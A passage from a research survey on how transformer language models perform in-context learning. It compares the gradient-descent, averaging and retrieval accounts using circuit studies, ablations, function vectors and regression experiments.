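They also object to the constructions themselves. At the scale of LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, the construction of von Oswald and colleagues would need more than 99.99% of the key and query weights to be zero, and the real weights are far less sparse. This objection is weak, because rotating the coordinates of the token vectors fills the matrices with nonzero entries without changing what the layer computes. Their other objection is that the factor $\eta/N$ in the construction depends on the number of demonstrations, and nothing explains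 how fixed weights would supply it. This is a real problem for linear attention, but softmax divides by the total weight automatically.

Shen and colleagues' argument from order is stronger. Gradient descent on the mean loss gives the same result for every order of the demonstrations. They put eight demonstrations from a news classification dataset into ten different orders, and LLaMA-7B's output probabilities varied more across those orders than they did after finetuning, even when the finetuning method processed the examples one at a time. This rules out an exact match with finetuning on the mean loss, but the model could still have averaging heads, because a causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which makes the representations being averaged depend on order.

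When they finetuned LLaMA-7B on the demonstrations, it was less accurate than when it had the same demonstrations in its prompt, and it favoured different words. Finetuning on eight news examples gave an accuracy of 42%, and reaching 69% took 512 examples. Finetuning only one layer's value matrix produced similar mismatches. But they ran up to 200 passes over the data, which is a poor approximation of a few training steps on a small model encoded in the activations, and they could not search every part of the network for such a model. They concede that the universal claim they tested "may be too strong".

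Weaker versions of the claim have some support. Deutch and colleagues point out that in-context learning changes each layer using only the layers below it, whereas ordinary gradients also depend on the layers above. A variant of gradient descent that trains each layer on its own prediction removes this mismatch. It raised the average similarity of the attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

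Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*, compared how useful an example is in the prompt with how useful it would be for training, as estimated from its gradient. When the examples and the test questions came from the same set of instructions, the two rankings correlated at 0.73 in a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.54 in a 3-billion-parameter one. With examples from other kinds of task, the correlations were between 0.07 and 0.21. Both measures would favour a relevant, well-written example under almost any mechanism, so the agreement on similar tasks is weak evidence of gradient descent.

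### A memory in the prompt

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced the mechanism, which comparisons of outputs do not reveal, in three base models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models had to label sentences. A prompt might contain up to twelve demonstrations, with complaints labelled "bar" and compliments labelled "foo", followed by a new sentence to label. Because the labels are arbitrary, the model must learn the mapping from the prompt.

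Gao and Gao measured the model's margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A margin of 2 nats means the correct label is about seven times as likely as the other. They then used interchange interventions between prompts that differ only in a sentence, the labels or the query.

They found that the demonstrations form a key-value memory, with one slot at each label token. The value vector carries the label, and the key vector carries the class of the sentence before the label, which about twenty heads in the middle layers copy into the label token. In the upper layers, about ninety "reader" heads compare the query's class with these keys and copy the labels whose keys match. These heads resemble the selective induction heads described earlier, except that they select by meaning rather than by distance.

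Two experiments separate the keys from the values. The table shows how much Qwen's margin changed, in nats, when Gao and Gao used the eight most selective readers and copied only part of the memory from the altered prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Effect of the whole change | Through these readers' keys | Through these readers' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels everywhere | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
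| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

Replacing a sentence with another of the same class had almost no effect, so the readers use the class and not the wording.

Other heads control whether the readers copy anything. Sixteen heads in the early layers mark each label token that repeats an earlier label. "Pooling" heads in layers 20 to 23 attend evenly to the label tokens and carry these marks to the end of the prompt, where they help form a signal that Gao and Gao call the gate. If no label repeats, the readers put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and copy no label in particular. Qwen gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class and 96% of the time with six.

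Another 24 heads, the "brakes", lower the score of the most recent label in the prompt. They offset the reader heads' bias towards recent demonstrations. Removing the brakes nearly tripled Qwen's margin but left the model biased towards the most recent label.

### Which parts average

The pooling heads come closest to computing a plain mean. Copying their value vectors from a prompt without repeated labels transferred 93–100% of the difference in the gate signal, while copying their keys transferred at most 10%. These heads average a marker of repetition rather than a loss. Their average works much like the label test of Bai and colleagues, which averages a function of the labels to decide how the transformer should proceed.

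The readers retrieve, but with only a weak preference for matching slots. Gao and Gao put the class preference of a single reader at 0.2–0.4 nats, so a matching slot gets about 1.2 to 1.5 times the weight of a non-matching one. With six slots of each class, 55–60% of the attention that goes to the slots falls on the matching ones. Such a head computes a broad average with slightly more weight on the matching slots, like a softmax head with small scores. When the labels are balanced, the uniform part of the average favours neither class, and the small preferences of many heads add up to an answer. Removing twenty readers together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing any single reader lowered it by at most 0.09. The most selective readers behave like a lookup and put 60–80% of their attention on the matching slots.

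The readers again divide their attention among demonstrations of the same class. One head gave the matching slots 18% of its attention in total when there were six and 19% when there were nine, so the average share per slot fell from 3% to about 2%. This is close to the $1/N$ rule, where $N$ is the number of matching demonstrations.

Rearranging the twelve demonstrations changed the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts, but the changes cancelled out across prompts and left the mean margin unchanged.

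To test whether they had found the main parts, Gao and Gao kept only 189 of Qwen's 1,152 heads active at the end of the prompt, along with the late feed-forward layers. These heads and layers produced a margin at least as large as the full model's, whereas a random set of the same size did much worse. Their account of the gate is less complete. Removing the heads that mark repetition cut the difference in the signal by only about half, and at most a third of the gate's effect on the answer passed through the readers they had identified. The three models also differ. When no label repeated, Llama still gave a label on 67% of prompts, and Qwen did on 10%.

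Gao and Gao conclude that in-context learning in this setting is retrieval, and they found no step that resembles a gradient update. However, the distinction is less sharp than this suggests, because one gradient step from zero also multiplies stored labels by the match between stored inputs and the query, as the kernel view of softmax showed. The models never learned rules about parity or the third letter of a word, but that does not rule out gradient descent. These properties were not linearly readable from the models' activations, so a linear classifier trained on the same activations would fail too. Later gradient steps do differ from retrieval, because they require residuals, which the circuit never computes. The circuit also never compares the losses of candidate predictors.

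### One wrong demonstration

Another test is to corrupt one demonstration and measure how much the model's accuracy falls. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters this way. The models had to infer an arithmetic operation in one task and the meanings of invented words in the other. One wrong demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. Accuracy still fell when there were eight demonstrations and seven were correct.

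If the model averaged its eight demonstrations evenly, the wrong one would have one eighth of the weight and the other seven would outweigh it. But in the arithmetic task, when the wrong demonstration changed Qwen3-4B's answer from correct to incorrect, the new answer followed the wrong operation 81% of the time. How much the wrong demonstration hurt performance also depended on its position. The researchers traced part of this to heads in the early and middle layers that attend mostly to certain positions, and to later heads that reduce their support for the correct rule. Switching off a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10%.

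These drops are in accuracy rather than in any head's output, so they do not directly measure the attention weights. The position effect and the uneven attention are better evidence against equal weighting.

### Recognising the labels and learning the mapping

Averaging may suit one part of in-context learning better than another. To classify a review, a model must recognise that the answer should be "positive" or "negative" and learn which reviews get which label. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate heads for these two parts in six models of 3 to 34 billion parameters, with eight demonstrations per prompt.

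Each label has an output vector, which the model compares with its final activations to score that label. A head counts as a task-recognition head if a large part of its output lies in the space that these vectors span. It counts as a task-learning head if the part of its output in that space points towards the correct label and away from the others.

In Llama3-8B, averaged over seven datasets, removing the top 3% of task-recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell too. Removing the top 3% of task-learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%. The model still usually gave a valid label, but often the wrong one.

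Part of this result is unsurprising, because the selection method picks heads whose output points towards the labels. Changing the prompts gives a more independent check. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the demonstrations, which destroys the mapping, removing task-learning heads hardly mattered. Removing the task-recognition heads they had found with the original labels had little effect once they replaced those labels with arbitrary symbols.

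A plain average over labels would be enough for task recognition, because the mean of four "positive" and four "negative" value vectors can point towards both labels without favouring either. Task-recognition heads attend more to the demonstrations' labels than other heads do, as they would have to if they were averaging the labels, but their total attention on labels does not show whether they spread it evenly. Task-learning heads attend mostly to the query, so they are unlikely to average over the demonstrations directly, though they may use information that earlier heads have gathered from them.

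### Function vectors

Researchers can also extract a task from a model's activations. A function vector, or task vector, is a vector that makes a model perform a task without demonstrations when added to its activations. The usual recipe records the outputs of selected heads at the end of many prompts for the same task and averages them:

$$v_{\text{task}} = \sum_{h \in H} \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} a_h(p),$$

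where $a_h(p)$ is the output of head $h$ on prompt $p$, $H$ is the set of selected heads and $P$ is the number of prompts. Yang and colleagues sum over the prompts instead, which changes only the scale. Vectors from their task-recognition heads brought accuracy without demonstrations up to about the level with them. For writing film reviews with a given sentiment, where there is no fixed set of labels, vectors from task-learning heads worked better.

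This recipe is not evidence that the model averages. The researcher computes the mean over $p$ after the model has finished, and takes it across separate prompts, not across tokens within one. This mean cancels whatever is specific to individual prompts, so a function vector can work well whether the heads averaged, retrieved or did something else.

### Numerical prediction

Regression on numbers would match the theory most closely. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen3 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters up to 49 noisy values of a function. They drew the functions from Gaussian processes, for which the best predictor is known. With enough demonstrations, the models' errors approached those of this predictor and were well below the expected error of copying the nearest input's label.

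Beating the nearest-neighbour rule means little here, because the functions and the noise have the same variance $v$. The copied label and the target each have their own noise, so the rule's expected squared error is at least $2v$, which is what always answering 0 gives. The comparison with the best predictor is more informative, but even perfect knowledge of the function would reduce the typical error by only 29% compared with answering 0. The best predictor is a weighted sum of the labels, although some weights can be negative, so a close match to it could come from one well-chosen average or from a computation over many layers.

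Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, tested five large models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 20 real scientific datasets. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always answering the mean. Giving the models the variable names raised the median $R^2$ by 0.34 with five examples, but by only 0.04 with 100 examples. An average over the demonstrations cannot explain the gain from names, which must come from knowledge the models already had.

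Ma and colleagues also built tasks in which two inputs had equal values in every example, so only their names distinguished them. Swapping the names reversed the predicted relation. As the researchers added examples that contradicted the names, the predictions shifted gradually towards the examples. In four of the five models, this shift was close to what Bayesian updating would require. A model could produce it either by weighing an average against a prior or by moving from one stored formula to another.

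None of these studies measures an internal estimate of risk. A suitable test would use prompts whose examples have the same best-fitting line through the origin but different amounts of scatter. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, one prompt could use the labels 2, 5 and 5, and another the labels 3, 6 and 4. Researchers could look for the mean loss in the model's activations, then alter it and check whether the model's stated confidence or its choice of predictor changes.
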